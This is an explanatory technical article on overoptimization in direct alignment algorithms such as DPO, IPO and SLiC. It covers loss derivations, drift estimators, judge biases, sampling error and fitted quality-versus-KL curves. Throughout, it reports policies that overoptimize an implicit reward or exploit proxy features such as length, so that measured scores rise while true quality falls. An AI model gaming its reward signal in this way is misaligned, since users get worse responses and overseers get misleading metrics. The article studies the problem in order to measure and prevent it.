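# Overoptimization in direct preference optimization and other direct alignment algorithms

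## What direct alignment methods optimize and what overoptimization means

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Pretraining on a large body of text initially sets these probabilities, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts them by training the model to imitate example responses. Developers usually then train the model on comparisons, because people can pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write a good one. Each comparison, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt x and two responses, one labeled chosen (y_w, for "winning") and the other rejected (y_l, for "losing").

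Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses to train a reward model, a network that scores each response, and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Direct alignment algorithms skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, with a loss much like a classifier's. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best known. Identity preference optimization (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) are closely related methods.

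Training without a reward model is simpler and takes less compute, but it is still prone to overoptimization, a problem familiar from RLHF in which training on the preference signal past some point makes the model's responses worse. Defining overoptimization exactly takes some algebra because the score that a direct alignment algorithm optimizes is computed from the language model itself. Below, the policy, π, is the language model being trained, and the reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts, usually the SFT model.

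### From preferences to the DPO loss

Most of these methods start from the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a numerical reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

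When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. The response with the higher reward is preferred with probability 0.73 if the difference is 1, and 0.95 if it is 3. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change these probabilities. Since each response gets a single reward, the model cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

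RLHF fits r to the pairs by maximum likelihood and then looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over responses that the policy itself samples. The KL divergence is the average, over those same responses, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy drifts, and the coefficient β sets the price of drift. The penalty has two purposes, according to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*: it keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

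DPO comes from solving this problem on paper. Fix a prompt, and reweight the reference model by the reward:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The normalizer Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this definition into the objective, as Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, do in their proof, turns the objective into

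β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π_opt).

Only the second term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the only maximum is at π = π_opt.

This closed form is hard to use directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues therefore read the equation in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

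r(x, y) = β · log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

The awkward last term depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. Putting the trainable policy π in place of π_opt and applying maximum likelihood yields the DPO loss for one pair:

loss = −log σ(m), with m = β · [log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))].

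The implicit reward of a response is β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The margin m is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The gradient pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, with weight β · σ(−m). This weight is large when the rejected response has the higher implicit reward, and it shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

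The proven equivalence with RLHF is exact but applies only to global minimizers of the loss. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves that the global minimizer of a direct loss is also the RLHF optimum for a reward that globally minimizes the matching reward-model loss. Azar and colleagues show that for DPO this holds even if human preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as the reward-model loss has a minimizer. Neither theorem describes the path that gradient descent takes on a finite set of pairs, and deployed policies come from somewhere along that path.

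### Three losses on one margin

DPO, IPO and SLiC share the form g(m), averaged over the pairs, and differ in the convex function g.

| Method | g(m) | Loss at m = 0 | Loss at m = 1 | Loss at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | log(1 + e^(−m)) | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.049 |
| IPO (squared) | (m − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| SLiC (hinge) | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

DPO's loss always falls as the margin grows, while SLiC's is flat beyond a margin of 1 and IPO's rises again past its target. The discussion of bounded margins covers the argument that the SLiC and IPO loss shapes protect against overoptimization.

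Papers define IPO with different target margins, so their coefficients aren't always directly comparable. The version in the table, which Tang and colleagues use, has a target margin of 1, so it pushes the bracketed difference of log-ratios in the formula for m toward 1/β. Azar and colleagues originally regressed that difference toward 1/(2τ), where τ is their regularization coefficient. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) likewise uses a target margin of 1/2. With a coefficient of 0.1, the target difference is 10 nats in the first convention and 5 in the second. Copying a coefficient between codebases without checking the convention can therefore double or halve the intended target difference.

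The SLiC loss has also changed since it was introduced. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) applied the hinge to plain log-probabilities, with no reference model, and added a cross-entropy term that kept the policy near its SFT starting point. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) divided by the reference model's probabilities, which gives the form in the table. The same paper describes DPO as logistic regression on preference data and SLiC as almost a support vector machine.

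In an example pair with β = 0.1, the chosen response has a log-probability of −50 under the reference model and −47 under the policy, and the rejected response has −48 and −55. (These are sums over all the tokens of a response, so values of this size are ordinary.) The log-ratios are +3 and −7, so the implicit rewards are 0.3 and −0.7 and the margin is 1.0. The DPO loss is 0.313, down from 0.693 at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model and every margin is zero. The implicit rewards give a probability of σ(1) = 0.73 that a person would prefer the chosen response. The IPO and SLiC losses, as written in the table, are already at their minimum for this pair, while DPO would keep widening the margin. IPO with a target of 1/2 would reduce it.

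Now suppose the policy's log-probabilities are −57 and −65 instead. The log-ratios become −7 and −17, the margin is still 1.0, and all three losses stay the same. But the policy now gives the chosen response about 1/1,100 of the probability that the reference model does. The lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair, which do not appear in the loss.

None of the three losses contains the explicit KL term that RLHF uses to limit drift either, so β restrains the policy only indirectly. Tang and colleagues expand the loss around m = 0, where training begins. Near that point, for the smooth losses, DPO and IPO, the first-order term pushes margins up and the second-order term penalizes their squares, which holds the policy near the reference model. The gradient of this squared penalty is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence if the responses come from the current policy.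 In offline training they come from a fixed dataset, so the penalty acts only on those responses and tracks the KL divergence less closely as the policy moves away from its starting point. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, treat this mismatch as an important source of the performance gap between offline and online methods.

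### Overoptimization with and without a reward model

Overoptimization occurs when further optimizing a proxy lowers true quality, which training is meant to improve. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the proxy score rises faster than quality but quality is still improving, this is not overoptimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the standard demonstration of overoptimization for explicit reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels are too expensive for thousands of measurements, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized GPT-3-series policies against the proxies, either by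 reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As optimization continued, the gold score first rose and then fell. It followed d(a − b·d) under best-of-n sampling and d(a − b·log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and a and b are fitted constants. Larger proxy models and more comparisons reduced the decline. Gao and colleagues also show that, under simple assumptions, independent noise in the proxy could slow the rise of the gold score but never reverse it. They attribute the reversal mainly to policies drifting into regions where the proxy had no training data.

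DPO trains no such proxy model, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) raised the question of how overoptimization would appear without one. The implicit reward takes the proxy's place. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that if a policy gives zero probability to every response that has zero probability under the reference model, it is the exact KL-regularized optimum of its own implicit reward. A DPO policy is therefore always at the optimum of its current implicit reward, and each training step changes both together, whereas RLHF moves the policy toward the optimum of a frozen reward model.

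The implicit reward, averaged over the policy's own responses, equals β · KL(π‖π_ref) by definition, so plotting it against drift would give a straight line whatever the policy had learned. Direct alignment therefore lacks the separate proxy curve that RLHF has to compare with the quality curve, and researchers plot true quality against drift alone. Training does visibly reduce the loss on the preference pairs, so overoptimization in direct alignment means that reducing this loss further makes the policy's responses worse.

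### Overfitting, overoptimization and excess likelihood

Papers on direct alignment describe three different failures in similar words. One is overfitting the pairs, which means failing to generalize from the training pairs to new pairs of the same kind. In an example from Azar and colleagues, people prefer one response to another 80% of the time, but the few labels in the dataset all happen to favor the more popular response. DPO's optimum on those labels gives the other response zero probability, whatever the value of β. When a model overfits, the loss on held-out pairs rises while the training loss falls. Gao and colleagues regard overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample.

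A policy can overoptimize the implicit reward without that warning. Held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, but a deployed policy writes its own responses, and the implicit reward may rank the held-out pairs well and the policy's responses badly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. For DPO and SLiC, they found little or no correlation between the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs and the win rate of the policy's summaries. For IPO, they found a weak correlation, which disappeared among models of the same size. Quality also often declined during the first pass through the data, before the models had seen any pair twice, so memorizing repeated examples cannot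 explain the decline. The models are small by current standards, but the experiment is enough to show that accuracy on preference pairs can fail to predict the quality of a policy's output.

Training can raise the likelihood of chosen responses too far. This likelihood is an absolute probability, which the margin does not determine. Some developers add a term to the loss to keep it high. Shi and colleagues tested whether higher likelihood improves results on Cohere's Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using a reward model to compare their outputs with those of other systems. Higher likelihood of the chosen responses did not reliably bring a higher win probability. A quadratic curve fitted the relation with about a quarter less error than a straight line, and very high likelihood went with worse results. It also went with better recall of facts, while slightly lower likelihood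 went with more varied output. Shi and colleagues call the effect "likelihood over-optimisation", but it concerns the probability of particular texts, and a policy can overoptimize its implicit reward while that probability is falling, as in the second version of the worked pair.

### Decline within a run and across runs

Overoptimization also refers to two experimental patterns. In the first, quality peaks and then falls over successive checkpoints of a single run, which bears on when to stop training. Nguyen and colleagues describe overoptimization as this kind of decline in performance as training progresses. The second pattern appears when a researcher trains several policies for the same number of steps with different values of β. Below some value, weaker regularization gives a worse final policy, which bears on how to set β.

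The two patterns look much alike when plotted against drift. Tang and colleagues trained summarization policies with values of β from 0.01 to 100 and evaluated each run every 2,000 steps up to 20,000. Checkpoints from neighboring values of β formed one continuous curve of quality against KL divergence, which suggests that training longer and regularizing less have much the same effect. Gao and colleagues had found something similar for reinforcement learning, where a KL penalty affected the gold score as early stopping would. The two are not fully interchangeable, though. For DPO, Tang and colleagues got the best results overall with β near 1. Runs at 0.01 quickly drifted far and lost quality, and runs at 100 stayed so close to the starting model that they had difficulty reaching peak quality.

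Comparisons of final checkpoints mix the two effects. In the 2024 experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, most of the weakly regularized runs did best within the first quarter of an epoch and then got worse. End-of-epoch scores would make their small β look like a bad choice, when part of the problem was training too long at that β. Separating the two effects requires measuring both drift and quality at intermediate checkpoints in every run.

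## Measuring drift and true quality during a run

To plot quality against drift, a researcher samples responses from the policy at the start of the run and at several checkpoints within the epoch. The prompts should be held out of the training data and stay the same throughout, with one response sampled per prompt at each checkpoint. For each response, the researcher computes the log-probability under the policy and under the reference model, and a judge compares the response with one from a fixed baseline. The log-probabilities give the drift and the comparisons give a win rate, so each checkpoint becomes one point on the plot.

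Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used 256 held-out prompts for every measurement and took four checkpoints within the epoch. Their baseline was the human-written summary in the dataset. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also estimated the KL divergence from 256 prompts, but used 2,048 for the win rate. A win rate needs more prompts because the declines of interest are often smaller than its sampling error with 256 prompts.

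### Estimating drift from the policy's own samples

The simplest estimate of KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the sampled responses. It is unbiased, although single terms and the average of a small sample can be negative. Tang and colleagues print the formula with the reference model's probability in the numerator, so code that copies it would estimate the negative of the KL divergence.

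The samples must come from the policy's full distribution, at temperature 1 and without discarding unlikely tokens. Other settings change the sampling distribution, so it no longer matches the probabilities used in the formula. If users will get responses sampled at a lower temperature, judging quality requires a second set of samples at that temperature.

The KL divergence tends to grow with response length because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. At an average of 0.05 nats per token, 100-token responses give 5 nats and 200-token responses give 10, so d rises from 2.2 to 3.2 even though drift per token is unchanged. Policies trained with DPO often write longer responses as training goes on, so it helps to report the mean length and the KL divergence per token along with the total KL divergence.

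Many codebases use other estimators, which Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared with the plain one. With r = π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x), they are:

- k1 = −log r, the plain log-ratio
- k2 = ½(log r)²
- k3 = (r − 1) − log r

The average of r − 1 over the policy's samples is zero in theory, so adding it to k1 leaves the mean unchanged. It also makes every term nonnegative, because log r is never greater than r − 1. Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. At a true KL divergence of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.4 times for k3. At 0.5, k3's advantage had nearly disappeared, with standard deviations of 2 times the true value for k1 and 1.7 times for k3, and k2 was 25% too high.

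A trained policy is usually much further from its reference model than that. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, used DPO to make GPT-2 write positive film reviews, then estimated the drift with one sample for each of 512 prompts. The plain average gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16. The k3 estimate averaged 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. It varies more because it includes the ratio r, which becomes enormous when a response is far more likely under the reference model than under the policy.

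Amini and colleagues propose a better estimator, which sums the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled response. It is unbiased and never negative, and its standard deviation in the same experiment was 0.11. It requires the full next-token distributions but no further passes through the models. Where those distributions aren't available, the plain average over a few hundred samples is accurate enough for most plots.

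Software often applies k3 to single tokens, where the ratios are usually less extreme. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* states that the estimate is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the policy being scored. On other tokens it is still nonnegative but estimates neither KL(π‖π_ref) nor KL(π_ref‖π), so logging k3 on the training pairs of an offline run does not measure drift.

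### What log-ratios on dataset responses measure

DPO code already computes log(π/π_ref) for every response in the dataset, which makes it a tempting free measure of drift. For responses from any distribution D, the average of this log-ratio equals

KL(D‖π_ref) − KL(D‖π).

If D is the reference model's own distribution, the first term is zero and the average is −KL(π_ref‖π), the negative of the forward KL divergence. The reverse KL divergence is KL(π‖π_ref). Rafailov and colleagues point out that the chosen responses approximately follow the reference model's distribution when developers have fine-tuned the reference model on them. Many datasets do not meet this condition. For example, the responses in UltraFeedback come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, as Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) note in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing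 the data distribution*.

The forward KL divergence mostly reflects changes in the probability of responses the reference model tends to write, and the reverse KL mostly reflects changes in the probability of responses the policy writes now. For example, a prompt might have only three possible responses, A, B and C, where A is chosen and B is rejected in every pair, and C appears in none.

| Response | π_ref | π | log(π/π_ref) |
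|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 0.79 | 0.199 | −1.38 |
| B (rejected) | 0.20 | 0.001 | −5.30 |
| C (in no pair) | 0.01 | 0.80 | +4.38 |

The reverse KL divergence is 3.23 nats, so d is 1.80, and the forward KL divergence is 2.11 nats. The average log-ratio of the chosen responses is −1.38, which matches neither divergence because the chosen responses are always A, while the reference model also writes B. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.39 and the DPO loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.516. The policy ranks every pair correctly, but 80% of its responses are C, and the pairs contain no information about C.

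In the same example, k3 is noisier than the plain average, with a standard error of 0.38 rather than 0.14 for 256 samples from this policy. There is a 77% chance that none of the samples is B, in which case the k3 estimate averages about 3.04, and a single B adds 0.74 to the estimate.

### Ways of judging quality

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give a theoretical reason to use win rates in *Preference learning made easy*. They require a score to rise with the probability that people prefer a response, and to weight each response by how often the model writes it. They prove that only the win rate against some baseline, or an average of increasing transformations of the preference probabilities, meets both conditions. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs does not weight responses by how often the model writes them. Since a win rate depends on the baseline, the baseline must stay fixed during a run.

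Human comparisons come closest to measuring what training is meant to improve. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call them the gold standard but note that they are costly and that the size and nature of the worker pool can bias them. Few projects can afford them at every checkpoint, but a smaller set of human labels is still valuable for checking a cheaper judge.

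Model judges are cheap enough to run on every checkpoint, but their verdicts also depend on features other than quality. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 adversarial comparisons. Swapping the order of the two responses changed 32% of the verdicts of the weakest judge, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 12% to 15% of the verdicts of the MiniMax models. A measure of bias from harmless padding was 0.55 for the Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Randomizing the order turns position bias into noise. Length bias does not average out, because later checkpoints may write systematically longer responses, and the judged win rate could keep rising after people would have noticed a decline.

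A length-controlled win rate is meant to correct for the effect of response length on the judge's verdict. An analyst fits a regression that predicts the verdict partly from the difference in length, then reports the predicted win rate at equal length. The correction can remove real gains in quality if longer responses are better because they contain more. It also has to extrapolate once the policy's responses are nearly always longer than the baseline's.

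Newer judges are not reliably better. Yang and colleagues found no significant gain between successive MiniMax releases on any of their datasets. Changing the judge midway through a run can move the curve even if the responses are no different, so anyone who switches judges should use the new one to rejudge the saved responses from every checkpoint.

In some experiments, a gold reward model judges the policy, and it makes no errors because its preferences define quality. Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model, relabeled the training pairs with it, and used it to judge policies of 770 million parameters. The results may not carry over to human preferences. Outside such experiments, a reward model trained on the same pairs as the policy is a poor substitute for a gold model. Tang and colleagues also trained smaller proxy preference models on the relabeled pairs,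 and these agreed with the gold model less and less as the policy drifted. Such a proxy is therefore least accurate when drift is large, which is also when quality is most likely to decline.

Tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or code with unit tests, need no judge of style, but they cover only a narrow range of behavior. Scores can stay flat while the policy becomes evasive or repetitive in conversation, and Chen and colleagues observe that knowledge and logic benchmarks largely miss qualities such as helpfulness. It is best to plot these scores as a second curve beside the win rate.

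### How a judge's errors distort the curve

Let W be the share of comparisons in which people would prefer the policy's response. The judge picks the policy's response with probability q₁ when people would, and picks the baseline's with probability q₀ when people would. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the win rate that the judge reports on average:

observed win rate = W · q₁ + (1 − W) · (1 − q₀).

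If q₁ and q₀ are both 0.8, a fall in the true win rate from 60% to 55% appears as a fall from 56% to 53%. Constant error rates multiply every change by J = q₁ + q₀ − 1, here 0.6, which shrinks the change but keeps its direction. Error rates that vary between checkpoints can reverse the direction. Suppose the later checkpoint writes longer responses and the judge favors them, so that q₁ rises to 0.85 and q₀ falls to 0.75. The observed win rate then rises from 56% to 58%, even though the true win rate has fallen from 60% to 55%.

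Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data when comparing two models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates there produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign. Checkpoints of one run are probably more alike than two unrelated models, but the length and style of their answers change with drift, so the assumption of equal error rates needs checking.

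To check, people can label a sample of comparisons from an early checkpoint and from a late one. The labels give separate estimates of q₁ and q₀, and solving the equation for W gives a corrected win rate:

W = (observed win rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

The correction becomes unstable when J is small, and its uncertainty must include the error in q₁ and q₀. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives confidence intervals for a bias-corrected estimate and a method for choosing how many responses of each type to label.

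### Sampling error and paired comparisons

A measured win rate has sampling error even if the judge is perfect. For a win rate p measured on n prompts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With a 55% win rate on 500 prompts, this is 2.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 59%. At the same win rate, the standard error is 3.1 points on 256 prompts and 1.1 points on 2,048.

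The difference between two checkpoints is even noisier. With a separate set of 500 prompts for each checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points, about the size of a decline that a developer might care about. To detect a true three-point decline 80% of the time at the 5% significance level, a developer would need about 4,300 prompts per checkpoint.

Using the same prompts for both checkpoints removes much of this noise, because some prompts are easy or hard for both. Suppose there are 500 shared prompts. On 60 of them the earlier checkpoint beats the baseline and the later one loses to it, and on 45 the reverse happens. The decline is again three points, but its standard error is now 2.0. McNemar's test, which Yang and colleagues use to compare judges, uses only those 105 prompts. If the checkpoints were equally good, an imbalance at least this large would still arise about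 one time in six. With 2,000 prompts and the same proportions, the chance falls to about one in 250. Fiedler recommends a bootstrap that resamples the prompts and keeps each prompt's results together, which also works for scores other than wins and losses.

Asking the same judge to vote several times helps much less than adding prompts. Yang and colleagues measured the correlation between errors in repeated votes on LLMBar and found 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. Going from one vote to five raised the accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 judge from 46.3% to only 48.2%.

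Noise can also create a false peak. If five checkpoints all have a true win rate of 55%, and their errors on 500 prompts are independent, the highest measured win rate will be 2.6 points too high on average. The next checkpoint will then seem worse. Remeasuring the apparent peak and the final checkpoint on fresh prompts guards against this.

### What the training dashboard shows

Training software usually logs several quantities at no extra cost.

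| Metric | Definition | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Average of g(m) | Overfitting, if it rises on held-out pairs |
| Margin | Average of m | How far apart the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses are |
| Implicit-reward accuracy | Share of pairs with m > 0 | How well the implicit reward classifies this kind of pair |
| Chosen and rejected log-probabilities | Averages of log π(y_w∣x) and log π(y_l∣x) | Whether the margin is growing because chosen responses gain probability or because rejected ones lose more |

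These metrics are useful for finding bugs, overfitting and runs that are not learning. They are not computed on responses sampled from the policy, so they cannot show whether its responses are getting worse. Barla and colleagues therefore call validation loss a loose proxy for response quality and an unreliable basis for early stopping. A fall in the log-probability of chosen responses is also ambiguous, because Tang and colleagues saw it in all their experiments, including online runs in which quality was improving.

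Implicit-reward accuracy is also easy to misread as the share of pairs in which the policy is more likely to write the chosen response than the rejected one. Chen and colleagues call that share ranking accuracy. Let c = log(π_ref(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)), which is positive when the reference model ranks the pair wrongly. The DPO margin can then be written as

m = β · [log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)) + c].

The implicit reward ranks the pair correctly once m is above zero, but the policy does so only when m exceeds β · c. With β = 0.1 and c = 20, a modest gap for long responses, m has to exceed 2, which means the loss on that pair has to fall below 0.127. On the dashboard, the pair counts as correct as soon as its loss falls below 0.693.

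This gap is large in practice. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. At the lowest validation loss, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the reduction in loss came from widening margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Released models of the time did no better. Zephyr 7B DPO, for example, ranked 42% of the pairs in one validation set correctly, while exact optimization would typically have given about 99%. Part of the shortfall arises because longer responses have lower probabilities whatever their quality, and chosen responses are often longer. Dividing log-probabilities by length raised the figure to 54%.

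### Ranking pairs well and generating badly

A model with poor ranking accuracy can still write good responses, and Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They tracked ranking accuracy and win rate while training Pythia 2.8B for one epoch of DPO, using GPT-4 to judge 500 responses at each measurement. Early on, both rose together. As the model's weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on test pairs was still improving. The model is small and old, and 500 responses leave a standard error of about two percentage points, but the result is consistent with Rafailov and colleagues' finding that loss and win rate were not correlated.

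Tang and colleagues also found that accuracy on preference pairs was a poor guide to response quality when they compared offline and online training with the IPO loss. Offline policies learned to classify 60% to 70% of the pairs correctly, while online policies stayed below about 50% but wrote better responses. High accuracy was evidently not necessary for good generation, and among the offline policies it had little relation to the win rate.

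Zhang and Ranganath give two reasons why a lower DPO loss may not raise the win rate. The first is that the training data is offline, so the loss can fall while probability moves to worse responses outside the dataset, as it could with response C in the worked example.

The second reason is that the loss measures how well the implicit reward predicts preferences, not how good the responses are. This would be true even if every pair came from the current policy. Suppose a reference model writes a good response 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, and β is 1. A policy that always writes the good response produces pairs of identical responses, which no classifier can separate, so its loss is 0.693. A policy that writes each response half the time produces some pairs that are easy to classify, so its average loss is only 0.40, even though its responses are worse on average. Zhang and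 Ranganath therefore advise choosing checkpoints for direct alignment algorithms by a metric other than the loss, such as win rate.

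## The rise and fall of quality, and how to fit a curve to it

The most detailed measurements of overoptimization in direct alignment come from 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues. They trained policies with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β for each combination of loss and size, for a total of 63 configurations. Each policy started from a model already fine-tuned to summarize Reddit posts and was trained for one epoch on 92,000 preference pairs from TL;DR, a dataset of such posts and their summaries.

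For all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. This pattern appeared both in the final checkpoints of runs with different β and in the larger set of points that included intermediate checkpoints.

Quality often peaked early. Weakly regularized runs usually did best at the first checkpoint after the start of training, 25% of the way through the epoch, so the true peak may have come even earlier. At 128 pairs per batch, that checkpoint came after about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150.

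Each curve from these experiments is noisy because each configuration ran with only one random seed and a win rate on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A small decline in one run would therefore prove little. The evidence is convincing mainly because the same shape recurs across losses and model sizes. Rafailov and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 2B with DPO and SLiC on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and found a similar pattern.

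The hump also appeared when win rates were plotted against forward KL divergence, estimated from the log-ratios of chosen responses on held-out pairs. Win rates rose as the chosen responses lost probability and fell only after that loss passed some threshold. A drop in the chosen log-probability therefore does not show whether a policy has passed the peak.

### Model size, loss function and length

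At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter policies drifted much further than the larger ones, began to decline almost immediately and had much lower win rates. The 6.9-billion-parameter policies were less prone to overoptimization.

In direct alignment, one network is both the policy and the implicit reward model, so we can't tell from these runs whether size matters for the policy or for the reward. Gao and colleagues varied the two sizes separately in RLHF. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, whereas larger reward models reduced the decline in gold score. By analogy, the small Pythia policies may have degraded mainly because their implicit rewards were poor.

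IPO policies generally ended training with less drift than DPO or SLiC policies at the same β, and they lost less quality. The 6.9-billion-parameter IPO policies showed little or no decline. Rafailov and colleagues connect this to IPO's fixed target margin, which DPO lacks. But SLiC also stops widening the margin beyond 1, and it behaved much like DPO. Reducing excessive margins, as IPO does, may protect quality better than only ceasing to widen them. Part of the difference may also arise because the same β restrains drift by different amounts under different losses. Comparing win rates at equal KL divergence avoids that problem.

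Length accounts for some of the overoptimization. Human preference data often favor longer responses, and DPO can amplify this bias. Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a length correction in the objective. This shifted the curve of win rate against KL divergence but did not remove the fall, and they suggest that it may have made overoptimization worse. The corrected policies had higher length-adjusted win rates but did worse than standard DPO at low KL divergence. If policies exploited only length, controlling it should have flattened the decline.

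To see how closely the implicit reward followed length, they also fitted a regression to the policies' own responses on held-out prompts:

log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = γ · |y| + error,

where |y| is the length of the response and γ is a fitted slope. They recorded R², the share of variation in the log-ratio that length explains, for each model size and checkpoint. It was highest for the smallest model, and at every size it was higher when the policy had a smaller KL budget. Their hypothesis is that a model with little capacity, or little room to drift, relies more on simple features such as length.

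These R² values can be high even if a policy does not favor longer responses. A log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a policy that differs from its reference by a similar amount at every token will have larger log-ratios on longer responses. This effect should be weaker when drift is small, because the average log-ratio per token shrinks faster than its spread as drift decreases. It therefore does not readily explain why R² was higher under small KL budgets, but it could contribute to the difference between model sizes.

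### The formula and its peak

Rafailov and colleagues fitted their win rates with the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(a − b log d).

Here d is again the square root of the KL divergence, and R is the gain in quality over the starting model. The gain per unit of drift, R/d, is a − b log d, so it falls by 0.69b every time d doubles.

To find the peak, differentiate:

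R′(d) = a − b − b log d.

Setting this to zero gives log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d* = exp(a/b − 1).

The second derivative is −b/d, which is negative for positive b, so this is the only maximum. At the peak, a − b log d* equals b, and the height is therefore

R(d*) = b · d*.

The curve returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is e times d*. A policy would lose its whole gain at about 7.4 times the KL divergence that gave the best result.

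For example, let a = 0.119 and b = 0.05, with R measured as a change in win rate. Then a/b is 2.38, d* is exp(1.38) = 3.97, and the peak is at a KL divergence of about 16 nats. The gain there is 0.05 · 3.97 = 0.199, or about 20 percentage points. The gain falls to zero at d = 10.8, where the KL divergence is about 117 nats.

The curve is very flat near its peak. The gain is 19.2 points at 9 nats and 19.3 at 25 nats, both within a point of the maximum. With 256 prompts per checkpoint, an experimenter could not reliably distinguish these policies and so could locate the peak only roughly. Because the curve is so flat there, a developer who stops somewhat before the estimated peak loses very little quality.

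### The win rate at zero drift

The formula gives R(0) = 0, which suits the reward-model scores of Gao and colleagues because they shifted every score so that the initial policy averaged zero. A win rate does not start at zero, because a fine-tuned model already beats the baseline on some prompts. Rafailov and colleagues use win rates instead of the gold score, but they print the formula without a constant and do not explain how they handled the starting win rate.

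Anyone fitting win rates should include it explicitly:

W(d) = W₀ + d(a − b log d),

where W₀ is the reference model's win rate against the same baseline, on the same prompts and with the same judge. This equation is linear in a and b, so an ordinary regression of W − W₀ on d and d log d, with no intercept, gives both constants. An error in W₀ affects every point, so it is worth measuring on extra prompts or estimating together with a and b.

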